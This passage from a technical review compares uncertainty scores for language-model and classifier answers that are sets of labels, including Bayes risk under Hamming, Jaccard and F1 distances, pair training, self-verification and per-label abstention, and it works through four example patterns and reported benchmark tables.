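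Each answer is best under a different definition. {C} is the most probable set. The empty set scores highest on Hamming similarity because no single label has a probability above one half. {A, B} scores highest on Jaccard similarity because it overlaps with three of the four sets. A single confidence score therefore cannot suit every user of the same distribution, and the best answer to return also depends on how the user counts mistakes.

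The experiments covered six datasets with 6 to 22 labels and three kinds of classifier. Shannon entropy ranked predictions by Jaccard similarity better than high probability did, by 0.05 on a transformed correlation scale. For exact match, no measure significantly improved on high probability. The choice of classifier usually mattered more than the choice between these measures. Predicting each label independently gave correlations 0.07 to 0.09 lower than using an ensemble that modelled dependence between labels.

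Top gap did worst throughout, although it has an intuitive justification. In *How Confident Is Your Multi-Label Classifier?*, a summary of the work, Park and Read describe a classifier that gives 35% to diabetes with hypertension and 34% to diabetes alone. They argue that such a near-tie should considerably reduce confidence. This is true for a user who needs the exact combination, but both sets contain diabetes, so the near-tie is no reason to doubt that diagnosis.

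Park and Read also used regression to convert the measures into estimates of accuracy. A combination of measures worked best for exact match and Jaccard similarity. When the combination predicted an exact-match accuracy between 90% and 100%, the actual accuracy was between 89% and 94%. When Shannon entropy alone predicted accuracy in that range, the actual accuracy was between 82% and 89%. The combination's lowest predictions for Jaccard similarity were far too low. When it predicted values below 0.1, the actual values were 0.33 to 0.37. The regression included a separate adjustment for each dataset, so a user would need examples with known answers from their own task to make such estimates.

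The peer-reviewed version, *Estimating Multi-Label Expected Accuracy Using Labelset Distributions* (Park and Read, 2025), reaches similar conclusions. But the experiments don't establish how well the measures work on lists sampled from a language model, because Park and Read calculated complete distributions and limited the number of labels to avoid sampling errors.

### Giving partial credit with Bayes risk

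Exact matching treats every difference between two sets as equally serious. A distance between sets can instead give small differences less weight. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) use such distances both to choose an answer and to score its uncertainty.

Let S₁ to S_M be the sampled sets and d(a, S) the distance between a possible answer a and a set S. The expected distance of a to the samples is

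R(a) = (1/M) Σ d(a, Sₘ)

The Bayes risk is the lowest value of R(a) over all possible answers. The answer with this value, called the Bayes-optimal answer, is the set closest to the samples on average. It does not have to be one of the samples.

The simplest distance is 0–1 loss, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for any others. R(a) is then the share of samples that differ from a, and the best choice is the most common set:

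Bayes risk under 0–1 loss = 1 − the largest share

This gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.83 and 0 for patterns 1 to 4. These values are one minus the consistency confidence of the most common set, so consistency confidence already gives no credit to a list with one mistake.

Hamming distance counts the labels that are in one set but not in both. To find the Bayes risk, consider one label k with inclusion frequency q_k. If the answer includes k, it disagrees about k with the 1 − q_k of samples that leave it out. If the answer omits k, it disagrees with the q_k of samples that include it. Hamming distance simply adds up these disagreements, so the best answer can settle each label separately. It includes the labels that appear in at least half of the samples, and

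Bayes risk under Hamming distance = Σ min(q_k, 1 − q_k)

In pattern 1, only C is uncertain, and it contributes 0.5. In patterns 2 and 3, each of the four labels contributes 0.5, for a total of 2. Pattern 4 scores 0. The total is the expected number of label mistakes if the true set were distributed like the samples.

The definition compares whole sets, but the final formula uses only inclusion frequencies, so this is also a label-wise score. It fails to separate patterns 2 and 3 for the same reason summed binary entropy does. Choosing between scoring labels and scoring sets is therefore partly a choice of loss.

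The two label-wise scores, Hamming risk and summed binary entropy, weigh small uncertainties differently. Ten labels with an inclusion frequency of 0.95 have a Hamming risk of 0.5, the same as one label with a frequency of 0.5, but their summed binary entropy is 2.86 bits, compared with 1 bit for the single label. Hamming risk is easier to interpret, because a user can compare an expected number of mistakes with the number they can tolerate.

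Hamming risk has no ceiling like log₂ N, but small samples bias it downward too. For a label with a true inclusion probability of 0.5, the estimated risk from 12 samples averages 0.39, because chance usually moves the observed frequency above or below 0.5, and either lowers the estimate. Estimates for the earlier five-label and ten-label questions would average about 1.9 and 3.9 instead of 2.5 and 5, though the twofold difference remains.

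The Bayes-optimal answer can be better than any sample. If a model gives {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} equally often, each label appears in two thirds of the samples, so the best answer is {A, B, C}. It differs from every sample by one label, whereas each sampled set differs from the samples by 1.33 labels on average.

But combining labels can mix labels from rival lists. In pattern 2, every possible answer has an expected distance of 2, and the rule that includes every label whose frequency is at least one half returns {A, B, C, D}. If all four frequencies were slightly lower, the rule would return the empty set, which the paper interprets as a refusal to answer.

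### Distances that depend on the length of the list

Hamming distance treats one missing label as equally serious in a list of two and a list of ten. Two other distances take length into account:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

F1 loss = 1 − 2|S ∩ T| / (|S| + |T|)

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of labels in both sets, and |S ∪ T| is the number in at least one. Both distances are 0 if S and T are empty. Leaving one label out of a list of two gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, while leaving one out of ten gives 0.1.

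Under either distance, the best set can't be found by deciding on each label separately, because adding a label changes the denominator. Tomov and colleagues note that the Bayes risk under F1 loss has no closed-form expression, although an efficient algorithm can find the best set. When there are only a few labels, one can also try every possible set.

F1 loss requires slightly more information than inclusion frequencies: how often each label appears in lists of each length. In patterns 2 and 3, every list has two labels and each label appears in half of the lists, so any given answer has the same F1 risk in both patterns. The best answer in both is {A, B, C, D}, which has an F1 loss of 0.33 against any two-label list. Under Jaccard distance, this answer has a risk of 0.5 in both patterns, which is the lowest for pattern 3 and tied for the lowest for pattern 2.

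A different score does separate the two patterns. Instead of looking for the best answer, one can draw two samples at random, measure the Jaccard distance between them, and average over all possible draws. The two draws may pick the same sample. In pattern 1, the two sets differ half of the time, with a distance of 1/3, so the mean is 0.17. In pattern 2, they also differ half of the time, but then have nothing in common, which gives 0.5. In pattern 3, two draws give the same pair one sixth of the time, pairs that share one label four sixths of the time, and pairs that share none one sixth of the time. The mean is

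(1/6) × 0 + (4/6) × (2/3) + (1/6) × 1 ≈ 0.61

The table compares the scores on all four patterns. The two entropies are in bits.

| Score | Pattern 1: one doubtful label | Pattern 2: two rival sets | Pattern 3: every pair | Pattern 4: same omission every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed binary entropy | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Entropy over distinct sets | 1 | 1 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Bayes risk, 0–1 loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 |
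| Bayes risk, Hamming distance | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bayes risk, F1 loss | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Bayes risk, Jaccard distance | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise Jaccard distance | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0 |

Only mean pairwise Jaccard distance gives four different values. This depends on the Jaccard formula as well as on comparing samples in pairs, since patterns 2 and 3 both have a mean pairwise Hamming distance of 2 and a mean pairwise F1 loss of 0.5.

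The score gives different values for the four invented patterns, but that doesn't show it works well in practice. Neither Park and Read nor Tomov and colleagues tested it as a measure of uncertainty. The score also has a weakness with short lists. If half the samples are empty and the other half are {A}, the mean is 0.5, the same as for pattern 2, even though only one label is in doubt.

Two scores together can also do this. Entropy over distinct sets separates patterns 2 and 3, and Hamming risk separates patterns 1 and 2. A user who sees both scores could also tell whether the samples disagree about a few labels or about most of the list, which they could not tell from a single number between 0 and 1.

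### Results on questions with several answers

Tomov and colleagues tested Bayes risk on *MAQA*, whose questions usually ask for all the right answers. They drew 20 samples per question from two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models at each model's default settings, and repeated the main tests on the larger Qwen-2.5-72B. GPT-4.1-mini converted each reply into a set of distinct answers, merging synonyms and ignoring explanations.

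They first compared ways of choosing an answer. Beam search looks for a high-probability reply by extending several partial replies at once. Of the other two methods in the table, one picks the sampled set with the lowest expected distance to the other samples, and the other picks the Bayes-optimal set, which may not be among the samples. Hamming error is the number of missing and wrongly added labels divided by the number of correct labels. Lower is better for Hamming error, and higher is better for F1.

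| Model | Hamming error: beam search | Hamming error: best sample | Hamming error: Bayes-optimal set | F1: beam search | F1: best sample | F1: Bayes-optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.892 | 0.838 | 0.729 | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.601 | 0.684 | 0.680 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.953 | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.698 |
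| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.554 | 0.495 | 0.477 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.755 |

The Bayes-optimal set had the lowest Hamming error for every model, 10% to 18% below beam search's. F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.576 for Gemma-3-4B, but by less than 0.01 for the other models.

An empty answer has a Hamming error of 1 because it misses every right label and adds no wrong ones. Beam search with Qwen3-4B, at 0.953, was barely better than returning nothing by this measure. A method can lower its Hamming error considerably by leaving out doubtful labels, even if the remaining list isn't much more useful. F1 gives an empty answer no credit on these questions. F1 rose only slightly, which suggests that the lists improved less than the drop in Hamming error implies.

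The gains were largest when the sampled sets varied most. When a model gave nearly the same set every time, all the methods returned nearly the same answer.

The second test checked whether Bayes risk identifies the questions with the worst answers. The table gives prediction–rejection ratios from the paper's appendix (higher is better), calculated by rejecting up to half of the questions.

| Model | Hamming: semantic entropy | Hamming: entropy over sets | Hamming: Bayes risk | F1: semantic entropy | F1: entropy over sets | F1: Bayes risk |
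|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.721 | 0.767 | 0.778 | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.391 | 0.585 | 0.776 | 0.644 | 0.597 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.648 | 0.701 | 0.743 | 0.629 | 0.617 | 0.691 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.641 | 0.769 | 0.785 | 0.619 | 0.682 | 0.742 |

Bayes risk did best for all five models on both measures, except for one tie on F1 with SAR, a method that gives more weight to the most relevant parts of an answer. All these ratios are well above zero, whereas the results in *The Illusion of Certainty* were near random. That paper tested questions that ask for a single answer. Disagreement between samples is easier to interpret on a list-all question because it has one correct set.

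For Hamming error, at least half of the improvement over semantic entropy came from converting the replies to sets, before any use of distance. With Gemma-3-12B, for example, entropy over sets accounted for 0.046 of the 0.057 gain. For F1, entropy over sets was no better than semantic entropy for three of the five models, but Bayes risk was clearly better. Partial credit therefore seems to help most when users judge answers by F1.

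The paper's appendix has separate tables of ratios for the Bayes-optimal and beam-search answers, but the two tables give identical numbers for the four smaller models. At least one table must be wrong, so it is unclear which answers these ratios describe. The paper also doesn't specify whether the F1 results use Bayes risk under F1 loss or under Hamming distance.

The appendix also reports concordance, and there the tables for the two kinds of answer do differ. Bayes risk still did at least as well as entropy over sets in every comparison with the four smaller models, but its advantage was at most 0.021 for Hamming error and between 0.014 and 0.077 for F1. Measured by concordance, entropy over sets therefore predicts Hamming error nearly as well as Bayes risk does.

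Hamming risk and the reported Hamming error are also on different scales. The risk is a number of mistakes, while the error is mistakes per right label. A question with ten right labels, two of which the model includes only half of the time each, has a risk of 1 but an expected error of only 0.1. A question with a single right label that the model includes half of the time has a risk and an expected error of 0.5. The risk therefore ranks the first question as more uncertain, although its error is likely to be smaller. Dividing the risk by the average length of the sampled lists might help, but the paper doesn't test this.

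### What a high Bayes risk guarantees

Tomov and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using Bayes risk. Let T be the true set. They define the model's true risk as R(T), the average distance between the true set and the sampled sets. Since the Bayes risk is the lowest value of R for any answer, it cannot exceed the value for T:

Bayes risk ≤ R(T)

They conclude that a high Bayes risk provably implies a high true risk. This is correct, but R(T) is the average error of a randomly sampled answer. The user sees only the system's final answer, and the inequality doesn't give a lower bound on that answer's error.

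Suppose five labels are right, each appears in 60% of the samples, and no wrong labels appear. The Hamming risk is 5 × 0.4 = 2, because the average sample misses two labels. But each label appears in more than half of the samples, so the Bayes-optimal answer includes all five and is correct. A correct answer can also have high risk under 0–1 loss. If the most common set is correct but makes up only 30% of the samples, the risk is 0.7 even though the reported answer contains no mistakes.

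The guarantee is therefore about the model's samples. If the Bayes risk is high, the model must often answer the question wrongly, but combining its answers may remove many of the mistakes. For distances that obey the triangle inequality, such as Hamming distance, the error of the Bayes-optimal answer is at most twice R(T). Calculating this limit requires knowing the true set.

A low Bayes risk does not guarantee anything about either quantity. In an appendix, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that a related measure of uncertainty can stay low when a model is confidently wrong. In Pattern 4, for example, the reported answer, {A, B}, is missing C. It therefore has a Hamming error of one label and a Jaccard distance of 0.33 from the true set, and it is not an exact match.

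Every score in the comparison table is 0 for this pattern, and all seven of Park and Read's measures indicate complete confidence. Evidential semantic entropy could be above 0 if the wording of the replies varied and left some probability unobserved. But it would be just as high if {A, B} were the right answer, so it would not reveal the missing label.

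## Asking the model further questions to separate ignorance from real multiplicity

Suppose two models each answer "acetaminophen" half the time and "ibuprofen" half the time. One has learned that both drugs are right, while the other treats only one as right but is uncertain which. Independent samples can't distinguish the two models because both produce the same distribution of answers. One way to tell them apart is to ask a follow-up question that depends on an earlier answer.

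### Showing the model an earlier answer

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes iterative prompting to distinguish a model's ignorance from a question having several correct answers. The method adds a possible answer to the prompt, asks the question again and checks whether the model's answer shifts. The addition should not affect the response if the model has learned which answers are right, but a model that is guessing may treat the added answer as evidence.

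Mutual information can measure the shift. If a is the first answer and b is the answer the model gives after seeing a, then

MI = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. Suppose the well-informed model still splits its answers evenly after seeing either drug. Each of the four possible pairs then has a probability of 0.25, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If the guessing model repeats the drug it has just seen 90% of the time, the two matching pairs have a probability of 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each. Then

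MI = 0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

so the method separates two models whose ordinary samples both have an entropy of 1 bit.

The method works only if ignorance is the main reason that models change their answers. Tomov and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and cite research on conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt contains. A well-informed model also gets 0.53 bits if it repeats the displayed drug 90% of the time because it is in the prompt, or if it treats "acetaminophen" as already said and names ibuprofen 90% of the time. The second reaction seems quite natural for a question with several right answers.

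Tomov and colleagues found that the concordance of iterative prompting for Gemma 3-12B fell from 0.90 on the single-answer questions of TriviaQA to 0.60 on MAQA∗ and 0.66 on AmbigQA∗. Its MAQA∗ score was 0.05 higher than that of semantic entropy, the largest gain among the six models. Three of the models showed no gain on MAQA∗, and iterative prompting never beat semantic entropy on AmbigQA∗.

This test compares a model's answers with estimated true shares, so its results don't completely settle how useful iterative prompting is. The method might do better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the test did not measure.

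Iterative prompting in this form cannot detect a stable but incomplete set. In pattern 4, where the model always answers {A, B} and the right answer is {A, B, C}, the first answer never varies, so the second cannot depend on it and the mutual information is zero. Comparing the two lists directly could work better. If the model adds C after seeing its own list, C is worth checking, although a prompt that hints at a missing label could also lead the model to add a wrong one.

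### Training on pairs of answers

A model's reaction to a displayed answer is hard to interpret because its training gives no information about how reliable that answer is. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, solve this by training the model on pairs of true answers. For each question, the model predicts one person's answer, then sees it and predicts a second person's. They compare the model to a student who can copy from a neighbour. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by copying, so the amount of copying shows how much the student doesn't know.

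They illustrate the idea with coins. A model may give heads a probability of 50% because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell which way a biased coin leans. If the coin is fair, seeing one head doesn't change the chance of another. Suppose instead that half the biased coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The probability of two heads in a row from an unknown biased coin is (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.41, so after one head the chance of a second is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82.

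The flips of any one coin are independent. They are dependent only for someone who doesn't know which coin it is, because the first flip gives information about the coin. Likewise, two experts who work separately give independent answers to a question. If giving a model the first answer improves its prediction of the second, the model must have lacked some information about the question.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into two scores. Let p(y) be the predicted probability of answer y, and p(y | y) the probability that the second person gives y if the first one did. The epistemic variance is

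V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

For heads on the unknown coin, the variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The true probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, so the prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.4 in either case, and its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance therefore equals the expected squared error of the predicted probability.

The other score is a confidence:

C(y) = p(y) / p(y | y)

The ratio of an answer's probability after the model is shown that answer to its probability before is 1 if seeing the answer doesn't make it more likely. The table applies this ratio to a question with four candidate drugs, each of which the model gives a probability of 0.25. Experts give each of the right drugs equally often, so the model's probabilities match the experts' answers only if all four drugs are right. If fewer are right, the model doesn't know which ones.

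| Right drugs | Entropy of the model's answers | p(y \| y) | Confidence C(y) | Chance that a sampled answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Two of the four | 2 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of the four | 2 bits | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Entropy is the same in every row, but 1 − C(y) equals the chance of a wrong answer. In general, 1 − C(y) is an upper limit on the chance of an answer that no expert would give. The proof that a model's answer distribution cannot identify epistemic uncertainty does not apply here, because training on pairs supplies extra information about the true distribution.

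### What pair training requires

The guarantees assume that the model is calibrated on pairs: among all the questions the model treats alike, its predicted probability for a pair of answers matches how often that pair occurs. They hold on average over such questions, not for each one.

Training requires at least two independent true answers to each question, for example from two pharmacists who don't consult each other. If both copy the same website, their answers will agree more often than independent ones would, and the model will look too uncertain. Two samples from the model cannot replace these independent answers, because they contain no new information about the true answers. Most existing models were not trained on such data, so a user cannot simply apply the method to a commercial chatbot.

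The confidence intervals are also wide. Johnson and colleagues show that the predicted probability differs from the true one by √(V/β) or more in at most a fraction β of cases, where V is the variance. To be 95% sure that the error is below 0.1, a user needs V to be at most 0.0005. For yes-or-no answers, a separate set of paired answers can correct a model that is not perfectly calibrated, but the paper's illustration uses a million examples.

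The team tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each label and to estimate the squared error of that prediction. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The errors in the table are summed over the classes.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
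|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network with a Gaussian-process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder version, but its estimate did not change. Its members had presumably learned similar wrong predictions, so they didn't disagree much. The pair models' estimates rose with their actual errors, and they were about as accurate on the original images as comparable networks without pair training.

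An experiment by Johnson and colleagues is closer to a name-one question. They trained a small language model from scratch to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each request has several correct replies, such as naming the digit, spelling it or saying whether it is even. Early digits appeared more often in training, so the model knew them better. The team sampled 120 statements from the model for each of the first 3,000 digits and checked whether they were true.

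The share of false statements was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. Filtering by C left about as few false statements, or fewer, as filtering by sequence probability or by the size of groups of answers with the same meaning. But some values of C were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed replies had values around 10,000. The team therefore recommends rejecting answers whose C is far from 1 in either direction.

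This is good evidence that the principle works, but the language model had only 19 million parameters and the task was artificial. Tomov and colleagues list pair training among the approaches they hope will replace methods applied to models that are already trained, but they did not test pair training on MAQA∗.

Pair training also helps less on list-all questions. If every expert gives the same complete list, the second answer always repeats the first, so p(y | y) is 1 and C(y) is the model's ordinary probability for the list. A calibrated model trained on one list per question would give the same number. In pattern 4, if a model gives {A, B} a probability close to 1, its confidence is also close to 1. Good calibration makes such errors rare across many questions, but the score would not reveal this one.

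### Asking whether an answer is right

Self-verification needs no special training. The system gets an answer, then asks the model whether that answer is correct. In the P(True) method, the model outputs "true" or "false", and the confidence is either the probability of "true" or the share of sampled verdicts that are "true". In Self-Ask, the model outputs its confidence as a number. Both methods have a variant that also shows the model several candidate answers.

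This should suit questions with several right answers, because a high probability for one answer doesn't lower the probability for another. Wang and colleagues report that such methods are more stable than those that derive confidence from the answers themselves, but less accurate overall. The table shows their AUROC results for Llama-3.1-70B on MACE, where 50 is chance level.

| Method | One right answer | Full mixture | Change |
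|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency confidence | 80.2 | 75.3 | −4.9 |
| P(True), token probability | 72.9 | 66.7 | −6.2 |
| P(True), token probability, with candidates | 76.0 | 71.1 | −4.9 |
| P(True), sampled verdicts | 68.1 | 63.5 | −4.6 |
| P(True), sampled verdicts, with candidates | 62.6 | 62.5 | −0.1 |
| Self-Ask | 66.5 | 63.9 | −2.6 |
| Self-Ask, with candidates | 66.5 | 66.1 | −0.4 |

The claim about stability holds for Self-Ask and for sampled verdicts with candidates, but not for P(True) with token probabilities, which loses at least as much as consistency confidence. The two steadiest methods also started low, so they had less room to drop. Consistency confidence is still better than all of them on the full mixture, though not for every model, as the earlier result for Qwen2.5-32B shows.

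Models also rate their own answers as correct too often. When the prompt included candidate answers, Llama-3.1-70B's average P(True) was 88.1% on questions with one right answer, but only 48.0% of its answers were correct. On questions with six right answers, average P(True) was 87.8% and accuracy was 61.7%. The confidence is stable partly because the model outputs "true" almost every time.

This may also explain why reading the token probability works better than sampling verdicts. If a model assigns "true" a probability of 0.97 for one answer and 0.90 for another, a few sampled verdicts will often all be "true" for both, so the two answers can't be ranked. With candidates in the prompt, the two methods had nearly the same average confidence, but AUROC on the full mixture was 71.1 with token probabilities and 62.5 with sampled verdicts.

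Self-verification did worse on whole lists. Tomov and colleagues included P(True) as a baseline when they tested Bayes risk on *MAQA*, and measured how well each score ranked questions by the Hamming error of the answer. P(True) had a concordance of 0.50 to 0.67 for the four smaller models, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for Bayes risk. A single verdict on a list cannot show that three labels are right and the fourth is doubtful. Asking about each label separately would avoid this, but neither team tested that.

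Asking about each label separately is also the most direct way to catch a stable but incomplete set. In pattern 4, if the system asks whether C is correct and the model's answer is yes, the contradiction with the twelve lists that omit C is a clear warning. Checking only the labels in the answer would miss the problem, because A and B are both correct.

Someone still has to supply C as a candidate. This is easy when the labels come from a fixed list, such as a set of diagnosis codes, and much harder when answers are open-ended. Some models also mark too many wrong options as correct when asked about each one, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues. The check fails if the model lacks the information that C is correct.

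### Asking for the whole distribution

A system can ask the model to state probabilities instead of inferring them from samples. In an example from Tomov and colleagues, the model forecasts tomorrow's weather as 80% likely to be sunny, 15% cloudy and 5% rainy. Such an answer can express real multiplicity by itself. If the model answers that half of people take acetaminophen and half take ibuprofen, it is describing variation among people, and it may have little uncertainty about that split.

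Uncertainty then appears as variation between replies. Let ℓ be the distribution that one reply states, H its entropy and E the average over all replies. The Bayes risk is

H(E[ℓ]) − E[H(ℓ)]

which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If every reply states 50% for each of two drugs, both terms are 1 bit and the risk is zero. If half the replies state 90% acetaminophen and 10% ibuprofen and the other half state the reverse, the average is again an even split, but each reply has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The risk is then 0.53 bits.

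The formula measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each stated distribution to the system's answer, and the best answer is the average of the stated distributions. The paper's general definition of risk reverses the two distributions. Because the divergence is not symmetric, the average is not the best answer under that definition.

Unlike entropy over distinct replies, this score is close to zero when the replies are almost the same. If half the replies state an even split and the other half state 52% and 48%, entropy over distinct replies is 1 bit, but the Bayes risk is about 0.0003 bits.

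Tomov and colleagues tested this on *MAQA* questions for which the true share of each answer had been estimated, using 20 replies per question. The table shows how well each score ranks questions by the divergence between the averaged distribution and the estimated true one.

| Model | Concordance, semantic entropy | Concordance, Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.724 | 0.744 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.708 | 0.753 |
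| Qwen3-4B | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.700 | 0.709 |

Both scores do clearly better than the near-random results on MAQA∗ in the earlier test. The results aren't directly comparable, because that test evaluated the distribution of sampled answers and used both base and instruction-tuned models, mostly from other families. But semantic entropy also does well here, so most of the improvement does not come from the new formula. For Qwen3-4B, Bayes risk does no better than the probability of a single reply.

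The stated distributions were poor. Averaging the replies reduced the divergence from the true shares for every model. For Gemma-3-12B, for example, it fell from 7.79 with beam search to 5.63. But the lowest average divergence for any model was still 5.03, whereas giving equal probability to 16 candidates that include all the right answers would produce a divergence of at most 4 bits. Higher values suggest that the models often left out a right answer or gave it almost no probability. The scores may therefore be detecting missing answers more than slightly wrong shares.

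Like mutual information between ensemble members, the score can be high even when the average is exactly right. It is also zero if a model gives the same wrong distribution every time.

Stated probabilities that add up to one also don't suit list-all questions, where several labels can be certain at once. A system could ask for a separate probability for each label and apply the formula to each, but the paper does not test this. In pattern 4, the model might give C a probability of 30% in every reply. The variation between replies would then be zero, but the 30% would still show that C should be checked. If the model never mentions C, neither the probabilities nor their variation would help.

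### Signals that remain when every sample agrees

Even when a model gives the same answer every time, its internal values may differ depending on whether it knows the answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) looks for this difference in the logits, the raw scores a model computes for each possible token before converting them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so with two possible tokens, logits of 12 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 0, about 98% and 2%. A score based on the logits themselves can treat the first case as more certain.

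Larger logits may not mean more knowledge, because standard training scores a model on the probabilities it gives, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves these unchanged. The size of the logits may still reflect how familiar a question is, but this has to be shown by experiment for each model. The method also needs access to the logits, which many commercial services do not provide.

If a model lists A and B but may have left out C, the token probabilities at the point where it stops writing may be the most informative, since large logits for A and B give no information about C. If C has a 5% chance of being the next label at that point, twelve samples will all miss it 54% of the time, but the token probabilities would show it in a single reply. However, Ma and colleagues found that these probabilities gave little indication of when a list would end.

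Probes trained on the model's internal activations are another possible source of evidence. Those trained by Tomov and colleagues are more useful for instruction-tuned models, whose samples usually agree. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5-14B on TriviaQA, a neural-network probe had a concordance of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. On MAQA∗, a linear probe scored 0.62 and semantic entropy 0.55. The advantage is small, and training a probe requires questions with known answers. These probes were trained to predict errors in the distribution over single answers. A probe trained on complete label sets could in principle learn to recognize incomplete lists.

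Models can also disagree with one another even when each one gives the same answer every time. On TriviaQA, the mutual information across three instruction-tuned models had a concordance of 0.87, higher than semantic entropy achieved on any one of them. On MAQA∗ it fell to 0.50, which is chance level, possibly because each model was repeating a different correct answer.

That problem is smaller for list-all questions, which have only one right set. If one model always answers {A, B} and another always answers {A, B, C}, at least one of them is wrong, and C is the label to check. A second model can therefore reveal a label that the first always omits, without anyone having to suggest it, as long as the second model doesn't omit it too.

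## Deciding when to abstain, on the whole answer or on single labels

The simplest way to act on a confidence score is to withhold any answer that scores below a threshold. Setting the threshold requires held-out questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face. After scoring the model's answers to these questions, one picks the lowest threshold at which enough of the released answers are right, since a higher threshold would withhold more answers than necessary.

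### One threshold for every question

Suppose a user wants at least 75% of released answers to be right and has 200 held-out name-one questions. Half of the questions have one right answer and half have six. The figures are invented, and consistency confidence takes only two values to keep the example simple.

| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with confidence 0.9 | 50 (45 answered correctly) | 30 (27 answered correctly) |
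| Questions with confidence 0.4 | 50 (10 answered correctly) | 70 (49 answered correctly) |
| Accuracy with no threshold | 55% | 76% |
| Share withheld at a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 70% |

Releasing every answer gives an accuracy of 65.5%, which is too low. A threshold of 0.5 raises accuracy to 90%, but the system then withholds 70% of the answers to questions with six correct labels and only 50% of the answers to other questions, even though the model does better on the six-label questions. Of the 59 correct answers it withholds, 49 are to six-label questions.

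With a separate threshold for each kind of question, the system could release every answer to the six-answer questions and still meet the target. It would release 150 answers instead of 80, and 81% of them would be right. Separate thresholds are hard to apply, though, because users rarely know how many right answers a new question has.

Wang and colleagues' results on MACE suggest this bias is real, since Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose with the number of right answers while its consistency confidence fell. These results are averages, so they don't show how many answers a given threshold would withhold. The size of the bias also depends on the score. When the model gave several candidate answers with a confidence for each, average confidence fell from 81.9% on questions with one right answer to 56.9% on those with six, the steepest fall of the 15 methods. When it stated its confidence in a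 single answer, the average fell only from 94.8% to 92.3%. But that confidence was far above its accuracy, which was between 48% and 62%, so most thresholds would let nearly every answer through, including many wrong ones.

A threshold is also only as reliable as the held-out sample. In the example, 72 of the 80 released answers are right, but with so few answers the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 83% and 97%. Measuring accuracy on the same questions used to choose the threshold overstates it, so the final check needs fresh questions.

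### Leaving single labels open

For list-all questions, withholding the whole answer can discard a lot of useful information. In pattern 1, half the samples are {A, B, C} and half are {A, B}. Only C is in doubt, but a system that refuses to answer also withholds A and B.

Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, study partial abstention, in which a classifier can include a label, exclude it or leave it open. They add a price for open labels to the usual loss. With Hamming distance, the total cost of an answer is

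cost = number of wrong decisions + c × number of open labels

where c is the cost of leaving one label open. If the inclusion frequency q_k is the probability that label k is right, the better of including and excluding it has an expected cost of min(q_k, 1 − q_k), as in the formula for Hamming risk. Leaving it open costs c, so the system should leave label k open when

min(q_k, 1 − q_k) > c

The system can again decide each label separately. If c is 0.5 or more, it never abstains on a label, because the better of the two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

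With c = 0.2, the rule includes labels with a frequency of at least 0.8, excludes those with a frequency of at most 0.2, and abstains on the rest. The table shows the results for the four patterns.

| Pattern | Decision with c = 0.2 | Expected cost | Expected cost without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one doubtful label | Include A and B, exclude D, leave C open | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2: two rival sets | Leave all four open | 0.8 | 2 |
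| 3: every pair | Leave all four open | 0.8 | 2 |
| 4: same omission every time | Include A and B, exclude C and D | 0 | 0 |

In pattern 1, the user gets A and B along with a note that C needs checking. In pattern 4, the system excludes C without warning, and the actual loss is 1 because C is correct.

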